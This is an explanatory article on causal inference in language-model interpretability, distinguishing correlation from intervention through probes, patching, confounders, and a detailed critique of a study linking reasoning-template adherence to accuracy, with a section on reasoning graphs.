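# Correlation and causation in explaining how language models reason

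## What it takes to show that something causes a model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have noticed that some kinds of written reasoning accompany correct answers more often than others. For example, reasoning that follows a familiar pattern of steps may end in a correct answer more often than reasoning that wanders, or a certain pattern of numbers inside the network may accompany correct answers. Such a correlation can suggest a causal explanation, such as that the pattern of steps triggers an internal process that finds the answer. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something, provides methods for judging whether the correlation supports that explanation.

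### How a language model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains that the next token is then usually either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

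Inside the model each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in one layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model then multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities.

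Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each earlier one. The more strongly the two match, the more information the head copies from the earlier token to the current one. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons computes a number and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the feed-forward block combines them into something that stands for the bridge itself. Any number or vector that the model computes while processing a token is called an activation.

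Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of weights that determine what each attention head and neuron does. Because nobody specifies what each part does, researchers have to find out afterwards what a given part contributes, much as they would with an organ.

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning trace is a single chain of thought, from one model on one question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI systems that work this way "reasoning systems" and notes that they need more computation both in training and in use. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward. In mathematics, a program can check the answer against a known solution, which *Deep Reinforcement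 Learning* (2026) gives as one reason the method became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Because this kind of reward depends only on the answer, it does not directly encourage a faithful trace, meaning one that reports the process that actually produced the answer.

Once the model has produced the trace, every later token, including those in the answer, can draw on it through attention. So the trace may help cause the answer, reflect something else that causes it, or both.

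### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers have three common ways of connecting activations to behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a model's activations. In an ablation they remove a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching they replace an activation in one run with its value from another run and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. The effect of the patch on a chosen score M, say how strongly the model favours the right answer token, is

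effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

A probe only observes a model, whereas ablation and patching intervene on it. This difference matters because a property can be present in the activations without the model using it. As Barez and colleagues point out, a vector can carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will read that information just as well. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. For example, a probe trained to identify parts of speech may instead detect how common a word is.

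### What can lie behind a correlation

Let X stand for "the trace follows a certain template" and Y for "the answer is correct". Structural adherence is a score for how closely a trace follows a pattern, and here it is simply yes or no. X and Y are correlated if p(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds, differs from p(Y), the overall probability of Y. They may be correlated because following the template makes the answer more likely to be right, but there are other possible reasons.

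A confounder is a factor that influences both quantities. *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a 2026 article on method in dental research, gives the example of exercise and gum disease. Smoking may affect both, so people who exercise could have healthier gums even if exercise had no effect on gums. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the difficulty of the question. An easy question may make the model more likely to write a tidy trace and, separately, more likely to answer correctly.

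A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose the template includes a step for checking the arithmetic, and this check mediates the template's effect by catching errors, which leads to more correct answers. A researcher who compares only traces with the same amount of checking will find that the template makes little difference, because the comparison holds constant the step through which the template works. To estimate the total effect, the researcher should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. The data alone often can't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator.

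Reverse causation occurs when a model's internal commitment to an answer influences the reasoning it writes. The final answer comes last, so it cannot cause anything in the trace, but an earlier commitment to that answer can. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such commitments in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of two-choice question. They took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written any reasoning, and built a probe to predict the final answer from them. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.9, and on questions about anachronisms the lowest score among the five models was 0.988.

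Logical deduction was the exception, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88. It was also one of the tasks where most of the models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 65.4% correct without a chain of thought to 89.6% with one. So on some tasks the answer seems largely settled before the reasoning begins, and on others the model works out at least part of it along the way. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report something similar for the choice of whether to call an outside tool, which a probe could sometimes read before the first token of reasoning. If the answer is already settled, an orderly trace may be a symptom of the model already being likely to answer correctly, and making another trace equally orderly would not make a correct answer more likely.

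Finally, a correlation can come from selection on the outcome. Suppose the template and correctness are unrelated in a set of 100 traces, with 25 in each of the four combinations. Someone assembling a dataset keeps every trace that is tidy or correct and discards the 25 that are neither. All the remaining untidy traces are correct, but only half the tidy ones are, so the template looks harmful. Inclusion in the dataset depends on both X and Y, which makes it a collider, a common effect of two variables. *Big Data, Data Science, and Causal Inference*, a 2021 primer for clinicians, warns that adjusting for a collider creates a non-causal association. Selection need not distort a study if its conclusions are only about the selected group. For instance, when Cox and colleagues deleted or falsified chains of thought, they used only traces that had ended in a correct answer, and the rates they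 found describe such traces.

A real effect differs from all these cases in what happens under an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), meaning that someone sets X to the value x from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have taken. Here p(Y | X) is the accuracy among traces that happened to follow the template, while p(Y | do(X)) is the accuracy when someone makes every trace follow it.

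### A template that predicts accuracy and does nothing

Following a template can correlate with accuracy without causing it. In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy questions, 80 of its traces follow the template and 20 do not, and accuracy is 90% in both groups. On the hard questions, only 20 follow it and 80 do not, and accuracy is 30% in both groups.

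| | Traces that follow the template | Traces that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| 100 hard questions | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
| All 200 questions | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | 42 of 100 correct (42%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 36 percentage points, which is statistically significant on any standard test, but within each group accuracy is the same with or without the template. Suppose that difficulty is the only thing that influences both whether the model uses the template and whether it answers correctly, and that imposing the template changes nothing else. If a researcher then imposes the template on all 200 questions, the model gets 90 easy ones and 30 hard ones right, or 60%. Accuracy is also 60% if the researcher forbids the template or leaves the model alone.

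The arithmetic shows where the gap comes from:

p(correct | follows) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

p(correct | do(follows)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The accuracies, 0.9 and 0.3, are the same in both lines, and only the weights change. Easy questions account for 80% of the traces that happened to follow the template. When the researcher imposes the template on every question, they account for half, because the template no longer depends on how hard the question is.

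Confounding can also hide an effect or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose the template raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 30% to 35% on hard ones, and the model uses it on 20 of 100 easy questions and 80 of 100 hard ones. The model then gets 47% of the questions right when it uses the template (19 easy and 28 hard) and 78% when it doesn't. The template looks harmful because the model uses it mostly on hard questions, but requiring it on every question would give accuracy five points higher than forbidding it.

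Real data have a similar pattern, at least for the length of the reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model could solve them and compared shorter and longer traces for the same question. On easy questions accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, and on the hardest it stayed low. Length and accuracy were clearly related only on questions that the model sometimes solved, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of that question's correct traces. Pooling the three groups would therefore mix any effect of length with the effect of difficulty. Comparing traces within a question, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also does, removes that confounder, but not one that varies between attempts at the same question, such as an early mistake that both lengthens the trace and makes the answer wrong.

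That limit also applies to the invented example. Adjusting for difficulty gives the right answer there because the example assumes there are no other confounders. We can't assume that with real traces, and the same table would fit several causal explanations. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a 2025 guide for anthropologists, who often cannot run experiments, explains that different causal structures can produce identical associations.

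Because of the 36-point gap, checking for the template is still a good way to guess which of the model's answers are wrong, as long as the mix of questions and the model's habits stay the same. The gap misleads only people who want to improve the model by making it follow the template.

### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls them seeing, doing and imagining. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research should state its claims in causal terms, and applies the three levels to refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request.

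At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and tests whether the activations h at some layer predict refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the behaviour. For example, an early layer might detect a mention of explosives, which leads to a refusal by one route and separately changes the activations at the layer under study. A probe at that layer would predict refusals very well, but erasing that change would not affect whether the model refuses. The earlier layer is a confounder here, just as difficulty was for the template.

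At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run normally, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual rate of refusal. If refusals go up, the researcher can say that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions of the test. This rules out the explosives explanation, because the researcher changed h directly. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

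Showing one way to produce a behaviour does not rule out others. In the terms Joshi and colleagues use, patching can show that changing a set of parts is sufficient to shift the output, but changing another set might shift it equally well. Researchers usually test whether a part is necessary by disabling it (ablation). If the behaviour clearly weakens, that is evidence that the model was relying on the part. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because a second pathway may have compensated for the missing part. Barez and colleagues observe that the sets of parts researchers identify are rarely all three of small, necessary and sufficient.

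Counterfactual questions concern a single case that has already happened. For example, suppose a model complied with a jailbreak prompt. A researcher might ask what change to the model's activations on that prompt would have made it refuse, with everything else held fixed. Establishing the answer shows only that the change would have caused a refusal in that run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of which variables determine which.

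An average effect measured at the second level is not enough to answer questions at the third. On the 100 hard questions, the model gets 30 right with the template and 30 without it. These may be the same 30 questions. Or the template may correct the model's answers to ten questions and make its answers to ten others wrong, which would change the result on twenty questions but leave the average the same.

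Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one, although Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims in a sample of interpretability papers could be read as making that jump. One apparent exception comes from *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), which proves that when only the prompt varies, all three levels yield the same probabilities for a language model, though they still mean different things. The first two agree because nothing comes before the prompt in that setting, so nothing can confound it, and watching how the model responds to a prompt is as good as an experiment. This does not help with the template, because the model itself writes the trace and computes the activations, and both depend on the prompt.

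### What a mechanistic claim adds

An intervention can establish the causal claim that some part of a model affects its answers without showing how it does so. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, follow the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise requires an explanation to cover the process from end to end. A mechanistic claim about a language model therefore has to identify the parts, describe how they are organised, and trace the route from input to output.

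The best-known example involves the sequence A B C A B, which many models continue with C. In a model with two layers and no feed-forward blocks, researchers found two attention heads that together explain this. The first, in the earlier layer, copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also carries the information that B came before it. The second, at the final B, uses that information to attend to C and raises its probability. Barez and colleagues call the pair a circuit, by which they mean a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

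The mechanistic claim predicts more than the causal claim that ablating the second head stops the model from continuing repeated sequences. The causal claim is true, and it is enough for anyone who only wants to disable the behaviour. If the mechanistic claim is right, damaging the first head should also break the behaviour, even though that head does not itself pick out C, and changing what the first head copies should make the second head attend to the wrong position. Testing either prediction could show that the mechanistic claim is wrong. In larger models, with feed-forward blocks and more layers, the mechanism behind the same behaviour is more complicated.

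Claims about reasoning in large models usually start much further from that standard. Someone might propose that the template works because numbered steps help attention heads find the previous result and carry it forward. This proposal describes a specific mechanism, and it fits the observation that tidy traces do better. But that observation also fits the proposal that easy questions produce tidy traces. A mechanistic claim that fits the observations but has not yet been separated from its rivals is a heuristic claim, which is reasonable to test but not to rely on. The first test is whether there is any effect to explain, and in the example with 200 questions there is none.

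## A worked case: following a reasoning template and getting the right answer

Chain-of-thought prompting has an effect to explain, unlike the invented example with 200 questions. A chain-of-thought prompt shows the model a few questions with worked solutions, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering a new question. A standard prompt shows the same questions with only their answers. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2025) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.7% right with the standard prompt and 77.7% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

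The researchers chose the prompt themselves and asked the same questions each time, so the difficulty of the questions can't account for the gap. But the comparison doesn't show how the worked solutions help. Yang and colleagues propose that the model uses the solutions as a template, and that copying their form limits what it can plausibly write next, which makes a correct answer more likely. They call chain of thought a "decoding space pruner", where the decoding space is the range of continuations the model might produce. They looked for signs of this pruning in the text the models wrote, the probabilities of the tokens, and the activity of the neurons.

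All three analyses share a set-up. Six models from 2024, three from the Llama family and three from Gemma 2, with 2 to 70 billion weights, answered questions from nine datasets. Three datasets test arithmetic, four test common sense (for instance, whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible), and two test symbol handling, such as joining the last letters of several names. Every prompt contained four examples. The models always chose the most likely next token and could write at most 300 tokens. The benefit of chain of thought varied considerably. Llama 3.1 8B went from 45.8% to 100% on Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, but only from 31.1% to 49.6% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

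### How the researchers score the template

Yang and colleagues first looked at single words, using four categories: words that mark time or sequence ("then", "so"), actions ("add", "="), places and people, and numbers. For each category, they measured how far the words in a model's reasoning matched the worked examples or the question. Sequence and action words tended to match the examples, while numbers tended to match the question, especially in arithmetic. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning takes its structure from the examples and its content from the question.

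The same overlap would appear if the wording of the examples had no effect and the model wrote as it had learned to in training. Almost any solution to an arithmetic problem contains "so" and "=", and its starting numbers have to come from the question. Replacing "so" with "hence" throughout the examples would be a simple test of whether the model copies the word.

They then defined a template for the reasoning as a whole:

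E_p —O→ E_g + S_l

Here E_p stands for the entities given in the question, O for an operation on them, E_g for the new entities that result, and S_l for a closing statement of the answer. In "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5", the numbers 3 and 2 are E_p, the plus sign is O, the first 5 is E_g, and the second sentence is S_l.

The study measures structural adherence by the "imitation count", the number of a model's traces that follow the template. According to an appendix, a program extracts the entities from the input, which in arithmetic are the numbers. It then checks that the trace contains an entity not in the input and ends with the phrase "the answer is". In Coin Flip and the last-letters task, where a trace may not introduce anything new, the program instead checks for more than four uses of verbs such as "flips" and "was".

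This rule is much looser than the formula. It doesn't require an operation or correct steps, so a trace with "3 + 2 = 6. So the answer is 6" passes. Even "The answer is 39", with no reasoning before it, might pass on a question that doesn't contain the number 39.

### A correlation over a handful of prompts

To get a range of adherence scores, Yang and colleagues gave the models GSM8K questions with GSM8K's worked examples and also with examples from other datasets. Each prompt became one point on a graph of accuracy against imitation count. The correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the model. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, and it ranged from 0.57 to 0.84. The correlation was statistically significant for four of the five models in this analysis.

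These correlations are high, but they rest on very few points. GSM8K has over a thousand test questions, so the position of each point is quite precise, but the reliability of r depends on the number of prompts. The paper prints eight chain-of-thought prompts, so each model can have at most eight points. The significance results narrow the range, assuming the usual 5% threshold and the same number of points for every model. With eight points, an r of 0.75 would have been significant (p = 0.03), so there were at most seven. With four points, even an r of 0.92 would not have been significant (p = 0.08), so there were at least five.

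A 95% confidence interval shows how much that matters. The standard method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n points. It then takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of z and converts the two ends back to values of r.

| Number of prompts | p-value for r = 0.75 | 95% interval for r = 0.75 | 95% interval for r = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.144 | −0.39 to 0.98 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
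| 6 | 0.086 | −0.16 to 0.97 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.052 | −0.01 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.99 |

The data for the model with the weakest correlation are consistent with anything from no relation to a nearly perfect one. Data for the model with the strongest correlation point to a positive relation, but its strength is uncertain. The other models add less evidence than one might expect, because all five were tested on the same few prompts. An unusual prompt will therefore be unusual in all five graphs.

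One such prompt can be enough to produce a strong correlation. Suppose that six prompts lead to adherence of 88, 89, 90, 90, 91 and 92%, with accuracies of 74, 71, 76, 70, 75 and 72%. The correlation among those six is zero. Adding a seventh prompt, badly suited to the task, with 40% adherence and 50% accuracy raises the correlation to 0.97. Dropping each prompt in turn and recalculating r would show whether something similar happened in the real data.

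Each point is a prompt, so the correlation also doesn't directly measure anything about individual traces. Suppose 90 of 100 traces follow the template under one prompt, with 80% accuracy overall, and only 30 of 100 follow it under another, with 40% accuracy overall. Suppose also that, within each prompt, the traces that follow the template are exactly as accurate as those that don't. The prompt with more adherence has higher accuracy, but under either prompt, knowing that a trace followed the template wouldn't help predict whether its answer was right.

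### What else a borrowed prompt changes

The prompts also differ in ways other than how well they induce the template. The examples from the Sports dataset discuss whether a hockey player might be called for slashing, and they contain no calculation. With these examples, the models followed the template less on GSM8K and got fewer answers right. With examples from the Date dataset, which involve counting days, the models did well on both measures. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that a prompt works when it induces a structure that suits the task.

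But examples about sport may lead the model to answer an arithmetic question after a remark or two, without doing the arithmetic. It would then write fewer new numbers, which lowers the imitation count, and make more mistakes. Giving such a trace the form of the template without the calculation would not help.

The prompt is a common cause of adherence and accuracy, as difficulty was in the example with 200 questions. The researchers set the prompt, so they can tell what changing it does, but they did not set adherence. Comparing prompts would reveal the effect of adherence on accuracy only if the prompt affected accuracy in no other way, and there are probably several other ways it does. For instance, a model can pick up more from worked examples than their layout. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gradually added faulty worked examples to prompts and found that enough examples could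 shift a model's decisions away from what it had learned in training, and that misleading ones made the model unstable.

An earlier version of the study explained the pattern by a common cause. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, also found that accuracy was higher with borrowed prompts that the models imitated better. They suggested that a model has to understand the examples to imitate them, and that this understanding makes its answers more accurate. If so, adherence is a sign that the model has understood the task, and forcing a model to follow the template without understanding would do little for accuracy. The explanation in the 2025 version is that the template itself guides the model to the answer, but the correlation fits both explanations equally well.

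Separating the effects of the examples' topic and structure would take an experiment that varies the two independently, with at least four prompts. One would have arithmetic examples that follow the template, and another would have the same calculations in loose prose without the stock ending. The other two would have sports examples written in the same two ways. If structure matters, accuracy on GSM8K should fall when the template is removed and the topic stays the same. If a borrowed prompt lowers accuracy because it demonstrates the wrong task, accuracy should fall when the topic changes from arithmetic to sports, with or without the template. Both effects may well exist, in which case the experiment would show which is larger. Comparing traces that a model writes for the same question under the same prompt would also remove the prompt as a confounder.

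### A phrase that may count towards both scores

A trace has to end with "the answer is" to count as following the template. If the program that marks the answers also depends on that phrase, a trace without it fails on both structure and answer, even if its answer is right. Yang and colleagues extracted the answers with regular expressions (patterns that a program searches for in a text), but the paper doesn't specify the patterns. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) uses the kind of patterns that would cause this problem. It searches for phrases such as "the answer is" and takes the last number in the text if it finds none.

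The choice of pattern can change scores as much as the effects researchers want to study. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) had Qwen3 8B answer the GSM8K test questions once, then marked the same text with three rules. Accuracy was 90.4% when the program took the last number, 87.9% when it took the number after a fixed marker, and 54.6% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) tried five extraction rules on five reasoning models and also found that scores depended heavily on the rule. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), marking by regular expressions gave many models substantially lower scores than reference labels did, partly because the program could not find answers in an unexpected format.

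A dependence like this could produce the whole correlation. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right whatever the prompt, and whether or not the trace contains the phrase "the answer is", but the program recognises an answer only after that phrase. A prompt that produces the phrase in 90% of traces will score 63%, and one that produces it in 40% will score 28%. Adherence and measured accuracy would then be perfectly correlated across prompts, although the template had no effect on any answer.

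The 300-token limit may also link the two scores. A trace cut off before its conclusion doesn't end with the phrase, so it can't follow the template. It will usually count as wrong as well, even if the scorer takes the last number as the answer, because in an unfinished trace that number is likely to be an intermediate result. Prompts whose examples lead the model to write needlessly long traces would therefore do badly on both measures.

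The 2024 version seems to have linked the two measures more directly. For each combination of prompt and dataset, Yang and colleagues reported how many of 50 traces imitated the examples and how many of those also reached the correct answer. If a correct answer counted only when the trace had imitated the examples, the second number could never exceed the first, and the counting alone would produce some correlation.

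Rescoring the text the models have already written could settle much of this, though not the question about topic and structure. A person or a second model could judge each answer regardless of its format, and the adherence score could leave out the closing phrase. Only the traces that hit the limit would need rerunning, with a higher limit. If r stayed high, shared measurement would no longer be a plausible explanation, but the borrowed prompts would remain one.

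### Certainty at the answer token

The second analysis looks at how certain the model is when it gives its answer. Yang and colleagues used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th option. With natural logarithms, two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20. They chose three datasets with a fixed set of options, which were five letters in AQuA and "yes" or "no" in Sports and Coin Flip. At the token where the model gives its answer, they took the probabilities of the options, rescaled them to add up to one, and computed H.

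Entropy was lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and much lower with chain-of-thought prompts than with standard ones. The tokens in the phrase "answer is …" also had higher and more tightly clustered probabilities with chain of thought. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the template narrowing the decoding space.

A simpler explanation is that the trace has usually stated the result by the time the model reaches the answer token. One of the Coin Flip examples concludes that the coin "will be tails up" just before it gives the answer, "no", so little uncertainty remains at that point. With a standard prompt, the model has to answer without working anything out first. Any text that contained the result would lower the entropy in this way, whether or not it followed the template.

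Experiments on small models support this explanation, at least for arithmetic. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on GSM8K. When the models wrote freely, the final answer matched the last number in the reasoning 96 to 97% of the time. Accuracy was about 99% when that number was correct and 3% or less when it wasn't. This is only a correlation, since a model that has solved the problem will naturally write the solution last. But Liu also inserted a wrong number at the end of otherwise correct reasoning, and two of the models gave that number as their answer 87 to 95% of the time. The third, Gemma 2 2B, did so only 12 to 19% of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion weights were also more resistant. The entropy results come from models of up to 27 billion weights and from questions with fixed options, so copying may explain only part of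 them, although a model can also rely on a stated result without copying it.

The earlier part of the trace also fits the pruning hypothesis poorly. Yang and colleagues write that chain of thought concentrates probability on fewer tokens at each step of generation, but these two measurements cover only the answer and the phrase that introduces it. In the 2024 version, they tracked the probabilities through the whole text. On GSM8K, the average token probability was about 0.95 with a standard prompt and 0.85 with chain of thought, and with chain of thought it fluctuated until the model neared the answer. Many of the dips came at punctuation and common words, where the model had several good alternatives. So the model was on average less certain of its next token while writing out its reasoning than with a standard prompt, and it became certain at the end, after it had already written the result.

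To separate the two explanations, a researcher could cut each trace just before it first states the result, add "So the answer is", and measure the entropy again. Most of the template would remain, so entropy should stay low if the template makes the model certain, and rise sharply if the stated result does. Liu made a similar cut and measured accuracy, which in Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 100% to about 40% on problems that the model had originally solved. That is still well above the 11% it scored with no reasoning, so the earlier steps carried useful information. A second test would keep the trace whole and change only the result. If the model were just as certain of the wrong answer, that would show that low entropy can be unrelated to good reasoning.

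The lower entropy of correct answers is even weaker evidence, because differences in question difficulty alone would produce it. The model is both more certain and more often right on easy questions.

### Counting neurons over different texts

In the third analysis Yang and colleagues counted active neurons in the feed-forward blocks, treating a neuron as active if its output was above zero. For each token that the model wrote they added up the active neurons in all layers, and then they averaged over the tokens:

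average count = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

A_t is the number of neurons active at token t, and T is the number of tokens in the text. On AQuA, Llama 3.1 70B had an average of about 820,000 active neurons with the standard prompt and about 790,000 with chain of thought, a drop of roughly 4%. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step structure leads the model to use a smaller and more relevant set of neurons.

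However, the two averages come from different texts. The standard examples for AQuA consist of answers like "The answer is (a)", so the model writes only a few tokens, which are always much the same. With chain of thought, it also writes sentences and equations. Different words activate different neurons, so the average could change just because the model is writing something else. Comparing only tokens that occur in both conditions, such as those in "the answer is", would remove part of this problem. A better test would be to place an identical worked solution after each of the two prompts and compare the counts token by token, because if the difference disappeared, the researchers would know that it came from the words the model wrote.

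A lower count of active neurons also doesn't necessarily mean less processing. In these models, a neuron with a negative output isn't counted as active, but it still adds to the residual stream, in the opposite direction. A neuron with a tiny positive output counts as much as one with a large output.

The differences were largest in the last third of the layers, and their direction depended on the type of task. With chain of thought, fewer neurons were active in these layers on open tasks such as GSM8K, where the answer can be any number or name, and more were active on closed tasks, meaning AQuA, Sports and Coin Flip. Yang and colleagues describe chain of thought as a "pruner" on open tasks and an "amplifier" on closed ones, where it might help the model compare all the options. But late layers strongly influence the choice of the next token, so activity there should also differ if the two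 conditions merely contain different words. The datasets also differ in more than their answer format, since Coin Flip traces repeat the same few words about coins and GSM8K traces are full of numbers.

AQuA's questions still make sense without the list of options, so a researcher could ask the same questions with and without the list. If the answer format determines whether late-layer activity rises or falls, removing the options should reverse the change.

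The explanation has also changed along with the data, which is another reason for doubt. In the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues found that chain of thought activated a larger share of the neurons in the final layer of Gemma 2 models, and they took this as a sign that the model was retrieving more knowledge. They had predicted the increase because they expected more cues to activate more neurons. In the 2025 version, they interpret fewer active neurons as a sign of focus and more as a sign that the model is comparing the options thoroughly. Each interpretation is plausible on its own, but together they allow both a rise and a fall to count in favour of chain of thought. The direction of the change therefore can't test the idea unless the researchers predict it in advance.

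### From "key factor" to "heuristic or suggestive"

In the body of the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues write that structural guidance, and not the logical correctness of the steps, "appears to be the key factor". Comparing the two requires a measure of logical correctness, but the imitation count does not measure whether the steps are right. They connect the claim to earlier studies in which models still did well after seeing illogical worked examples. But those studies changed the examples in the prompt, and a model that sees a flawed example may still reason correctly itself. The correctness of its own steps could then matter a great deal.

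The limitations section is more cautious. It describes the relation between observations and conclusions in interpretability research as often "heuristic or suggestive rather than strictly conclusive". It gives the correlation between adherence and performance as an example, and acknowledges that nobody has yet proved causality by intervening directly. This is a fair description of all three analyses. Yet a few lines later it says readers should treat the findings as "strong evidence supporting particular mechanistic hypotheses". That goes too far, because a correlation favours one hypothesis only if its rivals make the correlation less likely. Badly matched prompts and a shared scoring phrase would each lead us to expect a high r, as the template hypothesis does.

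In the abstract of the final version of *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, which appeared in July 2026, Yang, Zhao and colleagues still say only that chain of thought "may serve as" a pruner, but they also present the findings as a help in designing better prompts. The findings can help with that only if the causal claim is true. Otherwise, rewriting a prompt to raise its imitation count may mainly produce more traces that end in "the answer is".

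## Reasoning graphs that predict correct answers

The imitation count that Yang and colleagues used records only whether a trace follows a template. Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they may try an approach, check it, give it up and start again, and a yes-or-no score misses most of that. Other researchers turn each trace into a graph, whose nodes are steps and whose edges connect each step to the ones it builds on. They found that the shape of the graph predicts moderately well whether the answer is correct, but this doesn't show whether changing the shape would change the answer.

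### Turning a trace into a graph

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, built LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a reasoning trace into a tree in five stages. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first condenses the trace into a numbered outline. A program then splits the full trace into "thoughts" wherever it finds words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 next matches each thought to one or more steps of the outline, then labels it as a continuation of the previous thought, a new exploration, a backtrack or a check. Finally, a program arranges the thoughts in a tree.

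Suppose a model works through steps 1, 2 and 3 of the outline, then writes "Wait" and redoes step 2. The first three thoughts form a chain. The program attaches the fourth to the latest thought at step 1, as a second branch. A trace becomes a single line if the model never returns to an earlier step, and has many branches if it returns often.

A tree can't represent a step that combines two earlier results. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CoT2Graph, which allows a step to have several parents. For every pair of steps, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labels whether the earlier step contributes to the later one, in what way (for example, as a premise or as background) and how strongly. A program then merges steps that repeat the same content. On a sample of 95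 pairs, the labels matched the majority of three annotators (two people and one AI model) 85.3% of the time.

Both groups trained a graph neural network to predict from the graph whether the answer was right. Each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, and the network bases its prediction on the average of these numbers over all nodes. The network receives the positions and connections of the steps but not their text.

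### How much the graph adds to length

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, so the obvious baseline is a classifier that uses only trace length. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 traces for each combination of five models and four datasets, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. Adding the tree raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely. For a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only from 81.6% to 82.2% on programming problems.

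Banfi and colleagues compared all three methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

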